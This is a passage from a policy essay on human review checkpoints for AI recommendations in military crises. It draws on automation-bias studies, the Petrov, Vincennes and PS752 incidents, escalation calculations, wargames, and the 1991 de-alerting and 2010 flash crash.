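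Studies outside the military also suggest that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had little stake in the task. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. These are only a few studies, but they fit the West Point result.

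The sceptics' point about time pressure has some support. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on people who examine tissue samples, time pressure didn't make participants give in to wrong AI advice more often. But it did make them rely on the AI more heavily, and their performance fell further than time pressure alone would explain. Rushed reviewers may therefore make bigger mistakes rather than more frequent ones, which would still be a serious problem if the recommendation is to attack.

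### Deciding before seeing the machine's advice

If people lean towards whatever they see first, a checkpoint could make them look at the evidence before the recommendation. *First Impressions* (2026) found an effect of this kind with consumer reviews. AI summaries swayed people most when they came before the reviews, and often changed nobody's mind when they came after.

Some of the methods psychologists call cognitive forcing make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and others delay the advice. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* notes that both can reduce reliance on wrong advice. Explanations are less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch.

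Cognitive forcing doesn't always work, though. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. All three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. This failure may matter more in a military crisis than the successes, because predicting whether a patient will become violent is rather like predicting whether a rival's fleet is about to attack. A reviewer who has no good way to judge intent may gain little from answering first.

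None of this shows that a pause is useful by itself. A reviewer who has to wait ten minutes with nothing new to read could grow more confident in the machine.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgement, using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

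The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the tiebreakers were much better at confirming its correct answers. But the method did worse when the AI was wrong. People who had already reached the right answer and then saw wrong AI advice kept their answer 80% of the time. Independent tiebreakers rejected the wrong advice only 47% of the time, probably because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

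A military checkpoint shouldn't copy that voting rule, since a mistaken attack can be far worse than a missed opportunity. If one reviewer refuses an escalatory recommendation, a second reviewer shouldn't be able to outvote the first by agreeing with the machine. This will stop some good recommendations, since people in Berger and colleagues' data who initially disagreed with correct AI advice accepted it only 34% of the time.

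### Petrov, the Vincennes and flight PS752

The experiments can't reproduce the fear of being under attack, so real decisions are worth examining even though each is a single case.

One night in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer for a Soviet missile-warning system when it reported five American missiles that would explode in perhaps 20 minutes. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, because five missiles would do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would provoke retaliation. By most accounts, he called his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. Soviet ground radars never detected any missiles, but they could not have done so until several minutes after his call.

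Unlike the sensors, Petrov had an idea of how the United States would fight. This was good but not conclusive evidence. Brookings points out that another officer might have interpreted five missiles as a strike aimed at the Soviet leadership.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. After the airliner took off, the crew had 3 minutes and 45 seconds to decide whether it was a threat. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* describes how they misread the plane's speed, bearing and transponder signals. They decided it might be a fighter preparing to attack.

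The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the ship's Aegis radar system had worked properly, and that its records apparently showed the plane climbing and flying more slowly than the crew believed. The crew introduced an error that the system had not made, so Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion. That may be too strong, because the crew seem to have misread the data rather than deliberately overruled the system.

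Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that an officer looked for separate evidence by having a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the airports at either end were in different time zones and the flight was late. Around then, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned so sharply that objects flew around the command centre. Rogers told his regional commander that he meant to fire, and the commander agreed, but he was relying on what the ship had reported, so his agreement was hardly an independent check. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* adds that investigators faulted an officer for passing information to Rogers without properly verifying it.

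In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran was on high alert for an American attack. The crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar, which was off by 105 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. Iran's military had cleared the flight to depart, but the operator didn't know the aircraft on his screen was that flight. He reported a threat to his command and got no reply, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

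He fired anyway, and Rappler reports that he launched a second missile 30 seconds later, when the target kept going. According to Iran's own investigation, which OPSGROUP quotes, an operator who cannot reach the coordination centre is not authorised to fire without an order. The general in charge of the force said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

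| | Petrov | USS Vincennes | PS752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Perhaps 20 minutes before impact | 3 minutes 45 seconds, during a gun battle | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian general |
| Independent evidence | His knowledge of how the US would probably attack | A flight schedule, which a sailor misread | Civilian flight data, held elsewhere in the military |
| Authority to refuse | Could judge the alarm false, though doctrine favoured retaliation | The captain could hold fire | The operator was required to hold fire |
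| Contact with superiors | Reported a false alarm by telephone | The commander agreed, relying on the ship's report | No reply |

All three had the authority to refuse, so authority alone isn't enough to catch a bad recommendation. Time seems to have helped Petrov, and the best evidence in the other two cases was hard to use or unavailable to the operator. *Command and Control Failures*, part of a Canadian forensic report on PS752, notes that an Iranian military centre had civilian radar data and flight information for the plane. It is not clear whether or how that information was supposed to reach the missile crew.

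Iran's account deserves some caution because Iran was investigating its own forces. The Canadian team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* concluded that the unit had very likely contacted its superiors several times about earlier flights that morning, and that a 105-degree error should have been obvious to them. If so, the failure extended beyond one frightened operator to the whole chain of command.

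### How much the reviewer adds

A reviewer can have time and authority and still contribute almost nothing. The Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, puts a number on this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's answer is known. In their simplest case, the human share is

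H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the action taken and Y is the machine's classification. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a system assesses 100 ships and recommends boarding 50. An officer, who never boards a ship without a recommendation, checks each recommendation against port inspection records that the system did not have and approves 25.

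For a ship picked at random, the chance of a boarding is 25%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If we know the system recommended no boarding, the outcome is certain and the entropy is 0. If we know it recommended boarding, the entropy is 1 bit, because the officer approves half the time. The system makes each recommendation for half of the ships, so the average entropy is 0.5 bits. The officer's share is 0.5 divided by 0.81, or about 62%.

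Another officer has only the cargo manifests that the system has already read. A second reading of the same documents usually leads to the same conclusion, so this officer approves 49 of the 50. The chance of a boarding is now 49%, which gives an entropy of almost 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation leaves only 0.07 bits, so the officer's share falls to about 7%. If the manifests are forged, both the system and the officer will probably miss the forgery.

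The share measures an officer's influence, not the quality of their judgement. An officer who decided each of the 50 recommendations by coin toss would also score about 62%. If 49 of the recommendations were sound, the officer who refused only the bad one got every decision right with a share of 7%. A low share is therefore a reason to find out what the reviewer knows, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is rubber-stamping.

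In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. They assume that the person and the machine observe different, uncorrelated features. If both used the same data, the person would probably add less. They also find that the human share can be the same whether the person is in the loop or on the loop, if one ignores time, because the person has the same information either way.

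In their model, the human share was under 10% when the machine was three times as good as the person and both weighed mistakes similarly. It rose to 40–50% when the person used a very different threshold for acting. This suggests that a government could increase the reviewer's influence without better sensors by telling reviewers to treat a needless escalation as much worse than a missed interception, even if the system's designers weighed the two equally. Reviewers would then refuse more often, including when the machine is right.

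### Designing a checkpoint that can refuse

The most important requirement is that the reviewer examines evidence the system did not use. The reviewer should also write down a provisional judgement before seeing the recommendation. Two analyses by the same system don't count as separate evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photos and specifications. Participants followed the AI more when they saw that its two assessments agreed, though it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

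The same principle could apply to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, with a person carrying information from one to the other. That person would need evidence from outside the warning system to catch its mistakes.

Separate evidence is expensive because a force has to keep sensors or analysts that its main system doesn't absorb. This goes against the purpose of platforms that put everything on one map. Sometimes there will be no other source, and the reviewer can only wait for one or refuse the recommendation. A second reviewer adds to the expense. In Berger and colleagues' data, disagreements between people and the AI needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

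The minimum time should depend on how long it takes to get that evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds before an autonomous system may use lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. Relying partly on a study of drivers in automated cars, it argues that people need about three seconds to form a basic understanding of a situation and gain little after about seven. Five seconds may be enough to notice that a picture shows a bus, but not to find a flight schedule and convert the time zone. For a recommendation to board a ship or strike a base, the minimum should probably be minutes or hours.

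With a longer minimum review time, some targets will escape and some recommendations will go out of date. The extra time also won't help if the reviewer is busy with something else, as Captain Rogers was, so a force may need an officer whose only job during a crisis is to review recommendations. Somebody outside the unit should control the timer, because Hill and Gerras expect officers with a backlog to change a system's settings without permission.

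Refusing also has to be easy. The system should not act unless the reviewer approves, and a command to prepare a weapon should never be able to fire it. Superiors should not punish a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong, or reviewers will learn to approve. Under these rules, a commander will sometimes hold back when the threat is real. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an attacking fighter, waiting could have killed Americans.

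An armed force can slip known errors into exercises to check whether its reviewers ever refuse a recommendation. It should do this only on systems disconnected from live forces. The false alarm of 1979 came from a training tape, and a fake recommendation to attack could cause the accident the exercise was meant to prevent.

Reviewers also need to know when AI produced a finding. In the cargo ship case, officials apparently learned this too late. But marking a finding only as "AI" may not change much. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for AI and human advice (6.5% and 6.1%), but nearly twice as often when told that the source had been thoroughly tested. The label should therefore include how well the system has performed on this kind of question and what data it used. Somebody has to keep that information attached as analysts copy and summarise the finding. Readers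 may also stop noticing labels if nearly every report carries one.

Requiring a written reason can make the reviewer think, if the reason has to address how the recommendation might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this kind of question significantly reduced over-reliance, though the most effective methods were often the ones people found most frustrating. Tired officers will probably start pasting in the same sentence, and approving in batches would make that worse, so each escalatory recommendation needs its own reason. The written record could also be used to blame reviewers unfairly for a machine's mistake when they had little separate information and almost no chance of catching it.

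The hardest rule to write is what a unit should do when it cannot reach its superiors. Iran had the obvious rule, not to fire without an order, and the operator broke it. A technical lock that needs a code from the coordination centre would be more reliable, but an enemy could then disarm the unit by jamming its communications. If only one side uses such a lock, its rival has an extra reason to jam them.

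An exemption for self-defence reduces that danger, but it would also have covered PS752 if the operator really believed he was shooting at a cruise missile. Near an airport, it would be safer to give air defence crews a direct feed of civilian flights and to stop those flights while the defences are on high alert. Iran had not closed its airspace that morning. Closing it would have stranded passengers, cost airlines money and perhaps revealed the alert to the United States, but the crew would have had no airliner to mistake for a missile.

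## How a crisis moves when only one side pauses

A checkpoint controls only one side's moves, even if its reviewer is excellent. How much it calms a crisis depends on what the rival does during the pause and on whether the pause makes the rival more likely to act rashly. Two short calculations help separate these questions. Both use invented numbers because no armed force appears to have published real ones, so the results matter less than which inputs change them.

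### How many moves fit into an hour

If each side takes two minutes to respond and always waits for the other's move, the two sides make 30 moves in an hour. If one side pauses for ten minutes before each of its moves, it takes 12 minutes to respond while its rival still takes two. Each pair of moves then takes 14 minutes, so the two sides make about nine moves in an hour. If both sides pause, each move takes 12 minutes and they make five moves in an hour.

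| | Moves in an hour | Time until the sixth move |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side pauses | 30 | 12 minutes |
| One side pauses | About 9 | 42 minutes |
| Both sides pause | 5 | 72 minutes |

If it takes six moves to get from a first shot to a major war, each side's pause delays the war by 30 minutes, which is long enough to wake a president and ask a ship's captain what happened. The first column is misleading because it makes the second pause look much less useful than the first. As long as the two sides take turns, a one-sided pause adds half as much time as a shared one.

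Exempting immediate self-defence from approval reverses much of this slowdown. If only a third of the pausing side's moves need approval, its average response time falls from 12 minutes to a little over five, and about 16 moves occur in an hour instead of nine.

A rival that doesn't wait can move every two minutes whatever the other side does. It still makes 30 moves in the hour, including five during each pause, while the pausing side makes five. If neither side paused, they would make 60 moves between them. The pauses reduce the total to 35, but only by slowing the side that pauses.

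The two-minute response time isn't fixed either, because each side's choice of weapon affects how long the other has to react. Keating's Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) describes a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a professor at the Middlebury Institute. American forces try to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle management system then assigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but Chinese officers might have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether they are under nuclear attack. An American reviewer who refused to use the submarine would give them those minutes back, even if China had no checkpoint of its own.

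### How likely a false move is

Suppose each side has a 10% chance, over the whole crisis, of committing a false escalatory act, such as a strike based on a machine's error. Suppose also that a mistake by one side doesn't change the other's chance of making one. The chance that at least one side makes such a mistake is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

A checkpoint that catches 80% of these mistakes cuts one side's chance from 10% to 2%. If only that side has a checkpoint, the joint risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.9), or about 12%. If both sides have one, it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or about 4%. The first checkpoint removes about seven percentage points and the second about eight, so a government that waits for its rival to agree gives up nearly half the possible benefit in the meantime.

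The checkpoint's benefit disappears if it makes the rival error-prone enough. With an 80% catch rate, the joint risk returns to 19% once the rival's chance of a false act rises from 10% to about 17%. If the checkpoint catches fewer errors, a smaller rise in the rival's risk cancels the benefit.

| Share of mistakes the checkpoint catches | Joint risk with one checkpoint | Rival's chance of a false act at which the gain disappears |
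|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 17% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 17% | 12% |
| None | 19% | 10% |

Such a rise could come from the mutual fear in Schelling's model, if the rival thought the pause had made the side that paused more ready to strike first.

A rise from 10% to 17% would still be a very large reaction to a rule the rival can't observe, and it seems plausible mainly when the rival already expects a first strike. But if the checkpoint catches only one mistake in five, a little extra nervousness would be enough to cancel the gain.

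### What the independence assumption hides

The same false information may mislead both sides. During the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, misinformation flooded social media in both countries and pushed them towards more aggressive positions, according to Keating. Two armed forces could also make the same mistake if they used similar models to interpret the same public data.

In the extreme case, the two sides' systems always err together. The joint risk without checkpoints is then only 10%, but a checkpoint on one side leaves it at 10%, because the rival acts on the error even when the reviewer refuses to. Checkpoints on both sides, with independent reviewers, would cut it to 3.6%. In this case, advocates of shared rules are right that a one-sided checkpoint can't prevent the first false move, though it can keep the side that has it from making a second.

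One side's mistake can also provoke the other. If a Chinese system sinks an American ship by accident, an American counterattack doesn't count as a false act, because it answers a real attack. The 19% therefore covers only how a crisis might start to go wrong. With a checkpoint, an American reviewer might ask whether the sinking was an accident before approving the counterattack. The calculation leaves out this benefit too.

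A government that trusts its checkpoint may also take more risks. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Jervis wrote that better brakes wouldn't make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to be just as intimidating.

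If a side's checkpoint catches 80% of its systems' false recommendations, those systems would have to produce five times as many before as many got through as would with no checkpoint. But the checkpoint doesn't protect against other risks an overconfident government might take, such as sending its ships closer to the rival's coast.

Johnson also notes that leaders in a crisis tend to see their own moves as benign and the other side's as malign, so both sides can escalate while each believes it is the restrained one. A government with a checkpoint has better grounds than most for believing this, but its rival can't see those grounds.

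Finally, the calculation treats the crisis as a single event, but each move may carry its own risk. If every move has a 1% chance of being a false escalatory act, the chance of at least one in an hour is 26% with 30 moves and about 9% with nine. Slowing the exchange then reduces the risk even if the reviewer catches nothing, but only if the crisis ends at a set time, for example because the two leaders have arranged to talk. If it ends after a fixed number of moves, a slow crisis has as many chances for error as a fast one.

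### RAND's game in East Asia

Wargames with human players can test some of what these calculations leave out, such as how people react when a rival does something they don't understand. The best-known wargame on machine speed appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation.

In *The Serious Side of Gaming*, a 2020 RAND interview, Wong describes a game set in a future where China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

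Fukuda described the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. American and Japanese forces then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China just watched.

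China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

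These were the first deaths, and Wong recalls that they "really raised the temperature." China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong added that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage.

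On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions, and much of the equipment at risk was uncrewed. China left many decisions to machines but had crews on its ships and submarines because it had been slow to modernise them. RAND expected the American and Japanese approach to be less escalatory, since people can stop to think and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew.

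Of these games, this one comes closest to a one-sided checkpoint, and it at first seems to support the case for speed. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation account, the United States and Japan took a less escalatory approach that left them passive, while China could lead in deciding when to escalate.

But China's machines didn't use the initiative especially well. They first tried a blockade so small that it confused the other side and achieved nothing. The side with more human control was the first to kill people. American and Japanese players tolerated the loss of a cargo ship and several aircraft before choosing to sink the submarine. Human judgement seems to have delayed the killing by a few moves, but a checkpoint wouldn't have prevented it, because the people who would have had to approve the attack wanted it.

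It's also impossible to tell how much the outcome depended on whether humans or machines made the decisions. If the Chinese submarine had been uncrewed, sinking it might not have provoked a missile attack, even with the same machines making the decisions. The American and Japanese side wasn't consistently under human control, since it had set its missile defences to full autonomy.

### Autonomy settings as signals

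Players in RAND's game also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Keeping a person in charge may look like hesitation if governments show determination by handing control to machines. A government may then feel the most pressure to remove a human checkpoint during a crisis, when it needs one.

Switching a system to full autonomy may not work well as a signal outside a wargame, because a rival can't see the setting. Even in the wargame, China's only response to the fully autonomous missile defences was to watch the exercise.

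Restraint may be even harder to signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals involved in deterrence, especially those meant to de-escalate. A Chinese diplomat might take an American pause to mean that Washington is still deciding, while a Chinese decision-support system might record only ten minutes of inactivity.

RAND also found that crewed systems may deter a rival better than uncrewed ones. The mix of human decisions and uncrewed equipment may therefore do less to prevent a conflict, though it may be the safest once one has begun.

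### Hoover's misfiring defence system

Jacquelyn Schneider has led a series of US-China games for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, including the Taiwan game that Lamparth and colleagues used to compare experts with chatbots. Unlike RAND's game, the Taiwan game gave players a direct choice about a checkpoint.

In one simulated crisis, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan, and someone on one of the boats fires at a US helicopter. The carrier group has a new AI system that coordinates the defences of all its ships. According to the players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the system can run fully autonomously or leave the final decision to fire to a human. Full autonomy makes it 25–30% more effective in combat because it can engage targets faster, so the players know roughly how much effectiveness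 they would lose by requiring human approval.

Lamparth and colleagues told teams, at random, that the system had judged threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in tests. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the experts' choices. This is worrying, because a weapon that misjudges up to three threats in ten needs a checkpoint much more than one that misjudges one in 50. However, 48 teams may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

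In the second round, the president uses the system regardless of the players' advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, it wrongly opens fire on the militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Some teams then learned that China was moving to take control of the waters and airspace around Taiwan. Others learned that China was angry but had called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn. This difference affected the teams' choices, which suggests that the rival's conduct after an accident can matter a good deal.

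The scenario moved more slowly than the two-minute exchange in the first calculation. If "hundreds" means 300 incidents in three days, one occurred about every 14 minutes, so a ten-minute pause would often have fitted between them.

The game also provides little evidence on whether teams that insist on human control behave more cautiously later. Of the teams that were aggressive in the first round, 94% were aggressive again in the second, compared with 65% of the teams that had been restrained. But Lamparth and colleagues counted both full human control of targeting and firing and fully automatic fire as aggressive choices.

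Keating played a version of the game from the Chinese side in Washington in autumn 2025. Congressional-style policy staff and China specialists acted as China's top military leaders. Their system had reached 95% accuracy in tests, and they chose to use it, but only if a person gave the final order to fire. All the other groups also kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis got worse.

A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew. American politicians called for retaliation, and Washington appeared close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

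Hoover's designers needed an accident to create the second round, so the misfire isn't evidence that checkpoints fail. It does illustrate that a checkpoint must keep a system within the authority a person has given it. Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, a research institute, told Keating that this is the minimum requirement for meaningful human control.

All the groups wanted a checkpoint and kept it under pressure, which is encouraging. But they knew no one would really die if they responded too slowly, and Washington policy staff may not choose as Chinese generals would. Their choices are better evidence that American officials would adopt a checkpoint than that China would.

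### When players don't know what the rival's machines do

A government usually can't tell whether its rival's recommendations pass through a checkpoint. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment that comes close to testing the effect of this uncertainty. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, in a dispute with another, Purple, over a small ally of Green's. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same information, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government.

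Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference for most of the game. Both groups mixed diplomacy with other measures in the first round, and they judged the risk of nuclear escalation similarly. But in the third round, after Purple had launched large conventional strikes, players who knew about its AI favoured limited strikes in return, while those who didn't chose a stronger conventional response. Some of the second group argued that they had to escalate to de-escalate.

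If this result is real, keeping a checkpoint secret is risky, because a rival that doesn't know how American decisions are made may hit harder in a war than one that does. Publishing the rule might reduce that risk, if the rival believes it.

The evidence is weak, however. The researchers made about six comparisons between the groups. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons would have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one "significant" difference by luck. Purple also followed a script that called for escalation no matter what the players did, so the game couldn't show whether restraint by one side leads the other to hold back too.

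In one discussion, players who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the part of its network that supports decisions, partly to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. In effect, they wanted to force a pause on a rival that hadn't adopted one, but an attack would be a risky way to do it. In the other group, some players worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice even worse.

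### The experiment that is missing

No published game appears to have given a checkpoint to only one side and compared the result with games in which both sides or neither had one. RAND's *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compared human control with autonomy more directly, adapting a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. But it examined how the vehicles would perform in a small battle, not whether the battle would grow into a larger war.

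Researchers could run the missing experiment by adapting an existing game, because the Hoover Institution keeps its game materials and data in an open archive for others to reuse and modify. The new version would need real players on both sides and a running clock, so that one team could act while the other waited for approval. The organisers would assign checkpoints at random and tell only some of the rival teams about them. The checkpoints would also need to be able to stop the misfire.

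Such an experiment still couldn't measure the overall risk very precisely. The organisers would need about 390 games with a one-sided checkpoint and another 390 with no checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 19% to 12%. Language models could play that many games cheaply, but their choices depend so heavily on the setup that they would be a poor substitute for people.

Games with human players could test more realistically whether the rival changes its behaviour. If a one-sided checkpoint raised the share of rival teams that struck first from 20% to 50%, about 40 games of each kind would probably reveal it. Those games would need 160 teams, more than three times as many as Hoover's experts formed, but they would directly test the main objection to pausing alone. Smaller games would still show how players reach their decisions, which an article in War on the Rocks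 describes as much of the value of a game that people play only once or twice. The organisers could also ask the rival teams what they believed was happening during the pause, which none of the calculations can show.

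## What happened when one side slowed down alone

No wargame has yet compared a one-sided checkpoint with a shared one, but governments and stock exchanges have sometimes slowed down while others could carry on. Although none of these cases involved a checkpoint on an AI system's advice, they are useful because the rivals and traders had real stakes and we can see how they used the extra time.

### Bombers and missiles off alert in 1991

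For more than 30 years, American bomber crews had stood ready to take off at short notice with nuclear weapons on board. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that they would stop. The next day Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to stand down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Bush also promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for battle) from surface ships and attack submarines, and to destroy the ones that ground forces fire.

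There was no treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) quotes Susan Koch, a member of Bush's National Security Council staff, who recalled that officials put the package together in three weeks and that most of the American measures did not depend on a Soviet response. Cheney did, however, publicly challenge Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. He took Soviet heavy bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert, announced similar cuts in tactical weapons, and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

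Osgood's theory would predict this reply, but there were other reasons to expect it. Gorbachev had made similar proposals years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). A failed coup in Moscow that August had also given both governments reason to worry about who would control Soviet tactical weapons if the country broke up.

The risk to the United States was also small. The Minuteman II missiles were already due for retirement under the START treaty, which the two countries had signed in July. Each carried a single warhead, so the 450 missiles held fewer than a fifth of the warheads on American land-based missiles. American submarines stayed on patrol and could have retaliated if the Soviet Union had attacked.

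Taking bombers off alert resembles a checkpoint because it adds time between a warning and a response. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show nonexistent missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Crews whose bombs are in storage can't react to a machine's error that quickly. Unlike a checkpoint, though, this delay is physical and partly visible, because satellite images might show whether bombers are waiting beside a runway.

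The 1991 pledges on tactical weapons are a better match for a checkpoint in this respect, because a warhead is small enough to hide in a bunker. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, describes the pledges as politically rather than legally binding, and as impossible to verify. Even so, they led the two countries to take perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service.

This is more encouraging than the arguments about verification suggest. A rival may match a promise it cannot check, at least if it already wants to make the same change. A government that expects faster AI to help it win is in a different position from Gorbachev. The lack of verification also mattered more over time, because it became hard to tell whether each country was still keeping its promises.

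### The dispute over the remaining missiles

Both countries kept other land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, and people still disagree about whether to take those off alert too.

Supporters worry mainly about false alarms. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, made their case with Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel in *Scientific American* in 1997. An incoming attack could destroy missiles in their silos, so a president who receives a warning has only minutes to launch them or risk losing them. If the missiles need hours of preparation, a false alarm cannot lead to an immediate launch, even if everyone in the command post believes it. One way to create this delay is for maintenance crews to turn a safety switch in each silo, so that someone has to return to the silo before the missile can be launched. The delay is a stronger safeguard than a checkpoint because it works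 even if the reviewer makes the wrong decision.

Critics of lowering missile alert levels fear a race to restore readiness in a crisis. Suppose each side needs 12 hours to get its missiles ready, and one side notices three hours late that the other has started. For three hours, the side that started first can launch its missiles while its rival can't. Each government knows this, so a step that one takes as a precaution could push both into a race. The Obama administration gave this reason in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, when it decided against lowering the alert level of American missiles.

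Supporters reply that three hours would help an attacker little if it still faced submarines at sea, though this argument is weaker if a country's submarines are few or easy to find. Supporters can also choose methods that make restoring the missiles slow and easy to see, so neither side gets far ahead before the other notices. This would probably reduce the advantage of starting first but not eliminate it.

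A checkpoint is less likely to cause such a race, because a commander can switch it off in seconds, so the force is never unready for hours. For the same reason, it reassures a rival less.

### Two ways of slowing trade on 6 May 2010

The stock market crash that inspired the proposal for battlefield circuit breakers included two attempts to slow trading, and the market recovered quickly after only one of them.

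*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) is the main official account, written by the staffs of the American agencies that regulate futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

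Share prices fell soon after. By 2:42 the Dow Jones index was down 3.9% on the day, and it lost another 573 points, or about 5.5%, in the next five minutes, according to SEC chair Schapiro's testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article on battlefield circuit breakers gives a fall of over 9% in five minutes, but that was the total since the previous day's close. Even this total was too small to trigger the market-wide halt that existed then.

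At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The Dow reached its low about a minute and a half later, then regained 543 points in roughly 90 seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and one case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the regulators also judged the pause effective, and the timing is consistent with that.

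Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so if the pause worked, it probably did so largely by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another. A pause may therefore be useful even if nobody reviews a recommendation during it. But this pause stopped every buyer and seller of E-minis at once, which a one-sided checkpoint would not do. The halt was one-sided in the sense that share markets kept trading, but nobody could trade the same contract on another exchange.

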